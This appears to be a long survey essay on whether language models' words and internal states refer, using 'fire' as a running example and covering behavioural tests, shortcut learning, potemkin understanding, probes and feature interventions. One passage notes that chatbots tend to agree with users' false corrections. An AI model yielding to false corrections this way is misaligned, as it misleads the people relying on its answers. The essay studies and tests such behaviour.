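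Any system without intentions trivially meets the mildest version of the intention requirement, as does a parrot that has learned to squawk "fire". If a language model differs from the parrot, the difference must lie in its training, which adjusts its use of "fire" over countless contexts until it resembles people's use. One of the main disputes is whether such training can replace an intention to follow other speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require an implicit intention, of the sort a small child has but cannot explain. They consider it an open question whether models have one, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

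*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* requires a more specific intention and gives the example of Sita. She sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a baseball bat and assumes that's what she means. Most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention must have helped determine which kind of bat her word referred to.

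Sita need not have formed a conscious plan. She has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and according to the paper, her intention consists in the first concept having led her to speak. The paper denies that language models have anything comparable. They process tokens that often don't match meaningful units, and the letters "bat" receive the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. They are trained to predict tokens, so if they intended anything, it would be to do that. When people find a model's output meaningful, they are pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and the paper calls the result "ersatz meaning".

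The claim about "bat" is true only of the token's initial vector, before the surrounding text has changed it. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an earlier language model, which found that the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its senses. If a vector in the animal cluster leads a model to write "bat", the case resembles the paper's own description of Sita.

The resemblance is not enough, because the cluster might only collect similar uses of a word without referring to animals. On the paper's account, Sita's words get their reference from her concepts, so a model's words could not refer unless its internal states already did. Butlin reasons in the opposite direction, from the community's words to the concepts of those who use them. Anyone who accepts the paper's requirement cannot reason this way, because they would have to establish what the model's states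 refer to before they could say what its words refer to.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* also considers whether a model's output could have derived meaning, as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* does. The photocopier has no intentions, but it preserves the words of someone who had them. A model writes new sentences, so Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who developed the comparison, propose that its output is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The paper responds by imagining English*, a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. If people had written the same training text in English*, training would have produced the same model, so it is hard to see how the model could be sensitive to intelligibility.

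Defenders of inherited reference can accept this. The models trained on Earth and on Twin Earth would also be identical, but on the inheritance view their words for water would still refer to different liquids.

### Internalists and designers

Baggio and Murphy object to the externalist account of language itself. They accept that chains of use may explain how proper names and natural kind terms such as "water" refer. But they think the histories of use for "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" lead back to human concepts, because there is no object or sample at the start. "Here" raises a different problem, because it refers to the speaker's location, and a language model doesn't obviously have one.

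Baggio and Murphy hold an internalist view, on which a word such as "lion" refers to nothing in isolation. People refer by using words in grammatical structures such as "that lion", and facts about their minds explain how they do it. Baggio and Murphy think that language models lack the necessary mental structures, and conclude that neither the models nor their words can refer. They still want people to be able to call machine-written text true or false, and a model's biography of Peano could be neither if it had nothing to do with Peano. They therefore suggest that text can be about a subject even if the system that wrote it doesn't refer to that subject. For example, a model's summary of research on electrons is about electrons because the same claims would be about electrons if a person had made them.

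Interpreting a system's words by what human writers would have meant would be enough for checking a summary against the facts. It would not help decide whether the system has a concept with the same extension as the human one, because it relies on the human writers' meaning to determine what the words are about. Doubt about exactly what a word covers also affects "fire", which matches combustion less neatly than "water" matches H₂O. Even someone who accepts Kripke's causal chains of reference may doubt that a link to sample fires would settle every borderline case.

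Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that a model's words can refer but denies that they do so through chains of use. He argues that training uses people's texts only as data about sequences of words, as someone might count how often "and" appears in works of philosophy without caring what the works argue. On his account, a model's output gets its meaning from its designers, who built it to give true answers. Similarly, a thermostat has no intentions, but when it shows "70.3 F" it displays a truth about the temperature because its makers designed it to do so. A duplicate of ChatGPT that came about by accident would have no designers, so its output would not be true.

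*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* supports this description of training partly with ChatGPT's answers about how it works. Wheeler recognises that these answers don't come from introspection, but they are still weak evidence. The comparison with counting also omits that a language model goes on to use the words whose patterns it has learned, whereas counting occurrences of "and" doesn't lead to any new uses of the word. Designers can't have a separate intention for every English word, so presumably they have a general intention that the system's words mean what they mean in English. If so, "fire" would have the same reference on Wheeler's account as it would through a chain of use, and the designers would supply the intention to defer that the model lacks.

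### What a chain of use leaves unexplained

Rhee, a physicist, uses the word "Paris" to illustrate his objection to inherited reference. A chain of use leading back to the city doesn't explain how a model can write about the French capital in one context and Paris, Texas, in another. He argues that reference depends on a "referential profile", a structured set of dispositions to describe a thing, distinguish it from others, draw inferences about it and accept corrections. People also form their profiles through perception and memory, but language preserves traces of those profiles that a model can learn from.

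Rhee also explains how training could build such profiles into the model. When the model reads a context, it gives each possible next token *v* a score *z*ᵥ and converts the scores into probabilities *p*ᵥ. During training, the slope of the error with respect to each score is *p*ᵥ − 1 for the token that actually came next and *p*ᵥ for every other token. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, so the score of the token that came next tends to rise and the other scores tend to fall.

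Suppose the context is "The Louvre is in", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Berlin" 0.3. If the text continues with "Paris", the slopes are −0.4 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "Berlin", so training raises the score of "Paris" and lowers that of "Berlin". Over many contexts, such adjustments could give the model a profile for each city called Paris, spread over many parameters. Rhee thinks some hallucinations, in which a model fluently states something false, occur when a context activates the wrong profile.

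Rhee explains more than the others about how inherited patterns could guide behaviour. But the calculation's only standard of correctness is the token that came next, so his account leaves open whether a "fire" profile is a profile of combustion or of what people write about combustion. He claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference, which depends on language.

### A word that refers to fire and a state that doesn't

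If the inheritance view is correct, a model's word "fire" refers to fire, and people can take the model's sentences at face value and judge them true or false. But they cannot infer much about the model's conception of fire or its internal states, because the view requires so little of a speaker. For example, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even though the one thing Luke believes about Peano is true of someone else.

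A system might read rangers' reports about a moor and decide when to send a fire crew, using an internal state that becomes active when a report describes flames. If a ranger reports hot ground with smoke coming out of it but mentions no flames, the state stays inactive, and the system sends nobody and tells the ranger there is no fire. That statement is false because the system's word "fire" refers to fire. The word's reference doesn't prevent the mistake, because the decision depends on a state that tracks something narrower than fire.

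The ranger might reply that smouldering peat counts as fire. A person who deferred to the ranger would normally change both how she spoke and what she did. Butlin assumes that a system's concept will change along with its use of the corresponding word, but this system could adopt the community's usage without changing the state behind its decisions. It might agree, explain correctly how peat burns underground, and still send no crew the next time a report mentioned smoke without flames. To find out whether that state had changed, someone would have to see what the system did with the next report.

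## Can behaviour show that a system's concept picks out the same things as ours?

In a behavioural test, a tester presents cases to the system, records how it answers or acts, and compares the results with what people would say or do. People judge each other's concepts in much the same way, without looking inside anyone's head. The tester should record both answers and actions, because a system's actions can be inconsistent with its answers.

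### Five tests for a concept of fire

The simplest test is to describe or show various things to the system and ask which are fires. Clear cases such as campfires expose gross errors, but they can't show whether a "fire" state refers to combustion, visible flames, whatever people call fire, or passages about fire. Borderline cases are more useful. A system that excludes smouldering peat is probably not tracking combustion, and one that includes an LED fireplace may be tracking the appearance of flames. Peat can't separate combustion from whatever people call fire, because it is both, but the tester could use an alcohol flame that nobody has noticed, which is combustion that nobody has called fire.

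A system can also sort a case correctly for the wrong reason. For example, it might count smouldering peat as fire only because the word "smouldering" often appears near "fire" in text. A tester can check for this kind of error with a minimal pair, which is two cases that differ in only one property. The tester might describe a dish of burning alcohol at dusk, when the flame is visible, and then the same dish at noon, when it isn't. If the system's answer changes, it is probably responding to whether the flame is visible.

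Re-identification tests whether a system recognises the same thing under a new description. A tester might report a fire in a storeroom, then supply instrument readings from that room that show carbon monoxide and a rising temperature but don't mention fire. A system that relies on words about fire will probably not recognise the fire from the readings. But failure is weak evidence that the system's concept refers to something different from ours. A reader who doesn't know that George Orwell was Eric Blair can't re-identify him under the other name, even though her concepts of Orwell and Blair refer to the same man.

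A tester can correct a system about a thing or about the word for it. Someone who uses "fire" to mean combustion will stop calling the flames in a hearth a fire when she learns that they are LEDs. If she hears that people no longer call smouldering peat a fire, she may change how she talks, but she will still group the peat with a burning log. A system whose concept follows usage will stop grouping them together. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so the tester should include false corrections and check whether the system resists them.

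The candidates predict different responses to these changes:

| Change the tester makes | Combustion | Visible flames | Whatever people call fire | Passages about fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol burns at noon instead of at dusk | Same verdict | Verdict changes | Same, if people know it is burning | Same verdict |
| A burning house appears in a novel instead of a news report | Verdict changes | Verdict changes | Changes, except within the story | Same verdict |
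| The system learns that the flames in a hearth are LEDs | Verdict changes | Same, if looks are enough | Usually changes | Same, if the text still discusses fire |
| The system learns that people no longer call smouldering peat a fire | Same verdict | Same verdict | Verdict changes | Same verdict |

The remaining test compares a system's definition of a word with how it uses the word. This can show whether the system's answers fit any single concept, but it can't identify the right candidate by itself, because a system that defines fire as visible flames and sorts examples by whether they have visible flames will pass.

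All five tests compare the system with a human standard, and people's first reactions are a poor one. Someone who glances at an LED fireplace may call it a fire and take it back a moment later. Her verdict after learning the facts is better evidence of what her concept covers, and the tester should give the system the same facts before comparing its verdict with hers.

### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Quine pointed out that the word might instead apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages, so the speaker would say "Gavagai" on the same occasions whichever of these the word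 meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" suggests that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit, unless the local word he translates as "is the same as" actually means "belongs with". Quine thought that a translator could always keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translations of others.

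The example combines two difficulties. First, any finite record of use fits several concepts that differ on untried cases. A further case can decide between them, as smouldering peat does for combustion and visible flames, because it burns without a flame. Second, some rival concepts agree on every occasion of use, so further cases would never separate them. The concepts *rabbit* and *undetached rabbit part* have different extensions, since a rabbit's ear falls under only the second, yet the same situations prompt the use of both terms.

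The usual reply is that translators can use more than the record. They prefer simple translations, and "rabbit" requires fewer adjustments elsewhere than "undetached rabbit part". They also assume that the speaker shares their interests. People chase, cook and count whole rabbits, so a short word is more likely to apply to the animal than to a stage in its life. Further cases narrow down the remaining candidates. Quine could accept this as good advice to translators, because his claim was that no fact about behaviour makes one of the remaining translations the only correct one.

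Both assumptions are less secure for a machine. A rule that is simple for a person may not be simple for a neural network, and a system that has never chased or cooked anything may not share the interests behind our words. A model trained on human writing will pick up some traces of those interests, but we would have to test how many. Quine's harder problem gives no special reason to doubt machines, since it applies equally to other people. It also wouldn't matter to a fire service whether a system's concept applied to fires or to stages of fires, as long as the system sent the same crews to the same places. In practice, rival interpretations matter only if they would lead to different actions in some case.

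### What 300 correct answers establish

If a system's concept and the human one disagree on a fraction *d* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly drawn cases include no disagreement is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For example, if the concepts disagree on 1% of cases, the chance of finding no disagreement in 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 agreements in a row are fairly good evidence that the concepts differ on less than 1% of such cases. The same assurance about a difference of 0.1% would require about 3,000 cases. The probability that the concepts differ after the system has passed also depends on how likely a difference was beforehand, so it is not the same as the 5%.

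The calculation assumes that the tester draws cases from the same range of situations in which people will use the system. Suppose that one in five fires on a moor smoulders underground, and that the system's concept covers only visible flames. If the tester takes all 300 cases from reports of campfires and kitchen fires, which have visible flames, then *d* is zero among the cases she could have drawn, and the chance of finding no difference is 1, however many cases she tests. The system would pass the test and then miss a fifth of the fires on the moor.

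Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, draw the same distinction for units that researchers extract from a network's activity. They treat a concept as a set of cases. A unit separates a concept if it picks out exactly the right members of a given dataset, and it approximates the concept if it also fits closely outside that dataset. A unit can separate a concept and still cover large regions that the data never reached. Similarly, a system's correct answers on the cases tested don't show that its concept matches ours on other cases.

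Carefully chosen cases can reveal a mismatch that random cases miss, but only if the tester has already thought of the proxy the system might be using. If she suspects that it is tracking visible flames rather than combustion, a few minimal pairs with pale or hidden combustion could expose this.

### An X-ray classifier that learned the wrong thing

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, doubted these results because the X-rays of infected patients came from one source and those of other patients came from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

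DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. A network's score was the chance that it ranked a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. They report that the networks scored 0.992 on new images from the original sources but only 0.76 on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, losing about half of their advantage over guessing.

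The researchers then edited X-rays to find out what the networks responded to. Radiographers put a small marker on an X-ray to show which side is left or right, and the marker's style differed between the sources. In one positive image, substituting a marker from a negative image cut the network's odds for COVID-19 from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1, which was still a positive diagnosis. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture raised the odds. Each original and its edited version form a minimal pair, because the lungs stay the same while something irrelevant to the disease changes.

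The networks did respond partly to the disease. Maps of the pixels that mattered most sometimes highlighted the lungs, and DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for a minority of the performance. The networks' "COVID-19" output thus tracked a mixture of illness and image source. This failure is called shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happens to predict the label in its training data.

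Testing in a new hospital won't expose every shortcut, because some also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both collections. If men made up more of the infected patients in both places, a network could use sex as a proxy and still do well on the outside test. In a 2021 article by the Allen School, the researchers' computer science department at the University of Washington, Janizek warned that a system may seem to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems may become clear only over many. Even a large test set can miss a shortcut if its images come from the sources that supplied the shortcut. The networks scored 0.992 because their test images came from such sources.

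Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before training a system on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to a single irrelevant property, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If one can tell positive images from negative ones, the data contain that shortcut. The study found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result doesn't rule out shortcuts that none of the classifiers were built to detect.

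### Models that define a concept and misapply it

The X-ray networks gave no definition of COVID-19 that researchers could compare with their classifications, but language models can both define a concept and apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a short exam is a good test of a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few regular ways. Somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake.

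Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no person with a wrong interpretation would answer entirely correctly, so a person who passes must have *f*\*. The inference fails for a language model if it can misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't. The model could then pass with a wrong interpretation, which they call potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. Quine's linguist also assumes that the speaker's mind works much like his own, and the keystone argument makes that assumption explicit.

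To measure how common this is, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept. If the definition was correct, the model then had to classify examples of the concept, produce one that met set constraints, and edit one so that it did or didn't qualify. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they got 40% of the generation questions, 40% of the editing questions and about 28% of the classification questions wrong. The paper reports the classification result as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing.

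A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, criticises the study's framework and figures. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. The study also had no human baseline, and its main text says only that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and points to examples. The post also objects that the scaling makes the error rates look larger. It halves all three rates, but the paper describes scaling only the classification figures. The post's author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did.

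Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they required the model to answer several classification questions correctly, as well as give a correct definition, and then checked whether it could answer ten more. The stricter requirement improved performance only modestly.

Some of the failures are better evidence than others about which things the model's concept picks out. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. It could classify the lines correctly despite failing to write ones that rhymed, much as a person may know what a sonnet is and be unable to write one. Classification errors are more relevant because they put the wrong things in the category, though even these could be slips if the model would correct them on a second look.

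A separate experiment tested for incoherence by having each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge its own output in a fresh query. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with individual rates from roughly 1% to 32%. If a model offers something as a slant rhyme and then judges that it isn't one, no single set of slant rhymes fits both answers.

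Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar checks on ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 491 concepts that the models themselves had identified in exam and workplace questions, such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they produced a valid example of a concept and then judged it, and 0.67 when they did the same with an invalid example. The 2025 result is equivalent to 0.78 on this scale, midway between the two, which suggests little improvement. The comparison is rough, though, because the concepts and prompts were different. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in 2025, came close to perfect agreement on several of the new tests.

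Mancoridis and Hitzig also asked whether consistent models are more reliable. They compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, and the more consistent models repeated more of them. This pattern held after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on a medical exam. But it came from comparing only ten models, and it became much weaker when the researchers left out one of the twelve tests. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The result illustrates that a model can be consistent and still wrong, but it doesn't establish that consistency causes errors.

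The gap between stating and using knowledge also varies by task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested how well models recognise what story characters think or know, and how well they apply this to the characters' behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On another, the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, so some models were slightly better at application. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes such gaps to a lasting feature of language models, in which explaining a principle and carrying it out use separate pathways. That does not easily explain why the gaps were much smaller on the second benchmark, or why interventions in the 2026 study could recover part of the lost performance.

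Philosophers test definitions by looking for counterexamples and revising the definition when they find one. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models did this over ten rounds with 20 concepts, including accusing someone. The models seem to have gained little from the revisions. The study had no human players for comparison, and people might also struggle to improve a definition ten times in a row.

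### Tests for infants and animals

Psychologists have long had to study the concepts of subjects who can't define anything. To test whether infants distinguish cats from dogs, researchers show them pictures of cats until the infants lose interest, then show them a picture of a dog. If the infants look longer at the dog, they have noticed a difference. That difference might be one of kind or only one of shape, so the researchers repeat the test with different pictures. This sorting test uses attention in place of answers, and it leaves the same sort of ambiguity as a test with visible flames.

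*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, proposes that the methods researchers devised for infants, animals and patients with brain injuries could be used to test AI. The speaker suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. The abstract gives no data, but the studies of definition and use support this suggestion. If it is right, passing a test designed for infants would be weaker evidence for a model than for an infant. An infant who passes is likely to develop the ordinary human concept, as other infants do, but there is no comparable record for models. A model may also have been trained on descriptions of the test.

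Research on animals is a closer comparison, because the researcher can't assume a human mind. *Position* (2026) recounts how the nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes studied animals by imagining what he would do in their situation. C. Lloyd Morgan replied that nobody should attribute behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. If we applied his principle to AI, we would credit a system with a concept of fire only after ruling out simpler cues such as flames or vocabulary. The principle is useful for designing tests, but it is a weak guide to interpreting their results because the simpler explanation can be false. A language model that did well on every minimal pair in the fire table might still be using a complicated set of cues, but at some point it would be simpler to explain its answers by a concept of combustion.

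Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, is one of the best-known examples of reliance on a proxy. He answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers and with questioners the horse couldn't see. Hans's answers went wrong in both conditions, because he had been tapping until he noticed a slight, unintended movement by the questioner. More sums, or harder ones, from the same questioners would not have revealed this.

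## Can examining a model's internals show what its concepts refer to?

Oskar Pfungst had to watch the horse Clever Hans to work out what he was responding to. Researchers studying a neural network can record all of its activity, change any part of it, and run it again on the same input. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the advantage with a driver called Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never driven. She might have used a map, or she might have turned right whenever she could, in a town where that happens to lead to the school. Nobody could tell which method she used just from seeing her come home with the children.

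Finding a map-like structure inside a model doesn't show what that structure represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the part of the model that does the representing, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents. Researchers often use the word "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that finding a vehicle also establishes its content. They still need to show why the vehicle represents cats and not, for example, cat-shaped things.

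### What a test has to establish

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A "fire" state would meet these criteria if it carried information about fire, the model used that information to answer questions about fire, and the state could be active when there was no fire.

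Yetman measures information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*S*, fire) = *H*(fire) − *H*(fire | *S*)

Here *H*(fire) is the uncertainty about whether there is a fire, and *H*(fire | *S*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether the state *S* is active. This kind of information comes in degrees, and a state can carry it even if the state is sometimes active when there is no fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) contrasts such measures with the philosopher Fred Dretske's stricter notion, on which something carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one.

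Yetman keeps the information condition and adds three others that define what it is to use information. The information must be exploitable, meaning the system can adjust its behaviour to it. A driver who can navigate by a map of Toronto can exploit its information about the streets, but someone who can only use the map to mop up spilt milk cannot. Exploiting the information must also enable robust behaviour, which does not depend on conditions staying exactly the same. Finally, the state that carries the information must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the driver's behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

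Yetman drops Harding's misrepresentation criterion, which she based on the idea that correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones should explain failure. He replies that a driver who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and that a map that is accurate only about highways will still work for a driver who stays on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the criterion as redundant for identifying beliefs.

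Yetman may be right that a state can count as a representation without meeting this criterion, but a test of extension needs it. A state that is active for an LED fireplace is wrong if it refers to combustion and right if it refers to visible flames. Yetman's four conditions don't determine which of these it refers to, because a state that carries information about flames usually carries information about combustion too, and the model may use it to deal with both. He leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

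| Condition | Who requires it | What it means for a "fire" state | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Harding and Yetman | Its activity reduces uncertainty about fire | Train a probe to detect fire from the state |
| Exploitability | Yetman | Later parts of the model could make use of the information | Use a probe simple enough that the model could do the same |
| Behaviour | Yetman | The information enables the model to deal with fires in varied conditions | Alter the state and see whether the model's handling of fire changes |
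| Role, or use | Yetman (role), Harding (use) | The state is a cause of what the model does | Remove or replace the state and run the same inputs again |
| Misrepresentation | Harding | It can be active without a fire, or inactive with one | Look for cases where the state is wrong and the model goes wrong with it |

### Probes

Researchers have used probes to show that networks carry information about many things. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe many such results from 2016 to 2019, including work on syntactic categories and sentence length. They warn that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

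One danger is that a large probe might calculate something from the model's activity that no later part of the model could. Yetman compares this to a treasure hunt, in which a clever friend's success doesn't show that you could have followed the clues. Researchers therefore prefer small linear probes, because if a simple probe can extract the information, the rest of the model presumably can too. A small probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, since the model may be able to extract information that the probe can't. Harding recommends trying several kinds of probe and choosing the smallest successful one of each kind.

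A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives every word a random label, so that "kettle" might be labelled as fire and "ember" might not, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels follow no pattern, the probe can learn them only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scored 95% on the fire task and 60% on the control task would have a selectivity of 35 points. A probe that scored 97% and 94% would have a selectivity of only 3 points, so its success would be poor evidence about the model.

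Control tasks identify probes that are too powerful, but a simple probe can still detect the wrong property. Yetman discusses an experiment in which the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activity of LLaMA, a language model with 30 billion parameters. On six sets of statements, the probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably detected a property that correlates with truth in the original statements but not in general. For example, a probe that detected whether a statement's words often occur together would do worse than chance on the negated statements, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth but barely changes its words.

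Yetman replies that such a probe has still found information about truth, though indirectly, much as activity in the visual cortex carries information about objects through patterns on the retina. This fairly defends the claim that the state carries information. It doesn't show which things the state refers to, because a probe trained on campfires and kitchen fires could succeed equally well whether the state tracked combustion or visible flames.

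A successful probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe detects. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between how the input produces a representation in the model's activity (formation) and how that activity affects the output (use). Probing tests only formation, and even that result may hold for one model, layer or dataset and fail for another.

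### Removing or adding a direction

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction *v* of length 1 by removing it from the activity *x*. They replace *x* with *x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*, which has no component along *v*. If *v* is a direction for fire and the model uses it, the model should get worse at answering questions about fire. Yetman adds that the loss of ability must match the content that researchers think they removed. If they remove a state that they think encodes parts of speech, and the model only gets worse at telling dogs from horses, the state doesn't have the role they thought it had.

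The best-known success is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed only moves, such as A4 and E6, and did not describe the board or the rules. At its best, the model made legal moves 99.99% of the time. They trained another version on data that left out a quarter of the game tree. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time, even when the test games included positions from the missing part, which it could not have memorised.

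Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's activity whether each square was "black", "white" or "empty", but only non-linear probes worked. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe worked when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". When they added a direction to the model's activity that changed a disc from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

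This is strong evidence that the model uses these states. It also shows how a human label can fail to match a model's own categories. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" into "mine" or "yours", but only the description in terms of "mine" and "yours" matched directions in the model. The experiment doesn't settle whether the states refer to discs on a board or to something about the transcripts, because in Othello the moves determine the whole position. Reports of fire, by contrast, don't always match actual fires, because some of the reports are false.

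Adding a direction has the same limitation in a language model. When researchers amplified a feature for the brain sciences in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science. Amplifying a "fire" feature would presumably make a model write about fire, but so would amplifying a feature for visible flames or for the word "fire". A more informative test would be to add the direction while the model reads about a warm patch of moor and ask it what the fire service should do. A recommendation to dig for hot peat would be some evidence that the direction concerns combustion.

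A model might still use a direction even if removing it changes nothing. Yetman imagines a grease fire and a lightning strike that burn down his house at the same time. Either alone would have destroyed the house, so preventing one would not have saved it. Networks often contain such backups, and researchers can look for them by removing several states separately and then together.

One state can also carry information about several properties. To control for this, Harding proposed intervening on the information about one property and checking whether a probe for another still makes nearly the same predictions. If a probe for visible flames still worked after researchers removed the information about combustion, that would be good evidence that the model represents the two separately. But training separate probes for combustion and flames requires passages in which only one of them is present.

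In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how often an intervention affects only its target. They generated 382,459 simple sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activity of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By standard correlational measures, most features appeared to respond to only one concept. The researchers then took the feature that correlated best with each value, such as past tense, and set it to five times its highest recorded activation. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed.

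A feature's selectivity is its effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the others. At a score of 1, a feature affects its own concept as much as all the others combined. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data, and the best single feature reached 1.29. Because the effects on the other concepts are added together, a feature can score below 1 and still mainly affect its own concept. If there are eight others, a feature with a score of 0.5 affects its own concept four times as much as the average other one. Even so, a researcher who amplifies a "past tense" feature and sees the output change cannot assume that tense was the only cause.

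Mueller and colleagues also mention earlier work which found that most features that detect a concept in the input don't control it in the output. If this holds generally, it may be a mistake to look for a single "fire" state, because the features that respond to reports of fire could have a different extension from those that lead the model to write about fire.

### How well a label fits a feature

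*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes the usual automatic way to label a sparse autoencoder's features and check the labels. One language model writes a label for a feature, and another uses the label to predict whether the feature will be active on new examples.

A common way to score a label is to compare the passages it fits with the passages on which the feature is active. Suppose that researchers collect 1,000 passages, of which 100 are about fire. A feature is active on 90 of the 100 and on 30 of the other 900. Precision is the share of the active passages that are about fire, 90/120 = 0.75, and recall is the share of the fire passages on which the feature is active, 90/100 = 0.90. The F1 score combines them:

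F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

This evidence may not distinguish combustion from talk of flames, though most people would accept the label "fire" based on it. Suppose each of the 100 passages reports something burning and mentions its flames, and the other 900 do neither. The labels "combustion" and "talk of flames" then fit the same 100 passages, so they have the same precision, recall and F1. Their mutual information is also the same, about 0.29 bits out of an initial uncertainty of 0.47 bits.

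To separate the labels, the researchers could add 50 reports of peat or embers smouldering without flames and 50 passages about LED fireplaces or paintings of flames. If the feature is active on 5 of the smouldering passages and 40 of the others, the scores come apart:

| Passages | F1 for "combustion" | F1 for "talk of flames" |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| With the 100 new passages | 0.60 | 0.83 |

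The methods for finding features have the same limit. Mueller and colleagues note that if two concepts always occur together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions. In their experiments, probes began to get worse at identifying the known concepts once the correlation between two of them passed 0.5, but still did better than autoencoder features until it reached about 0.9.

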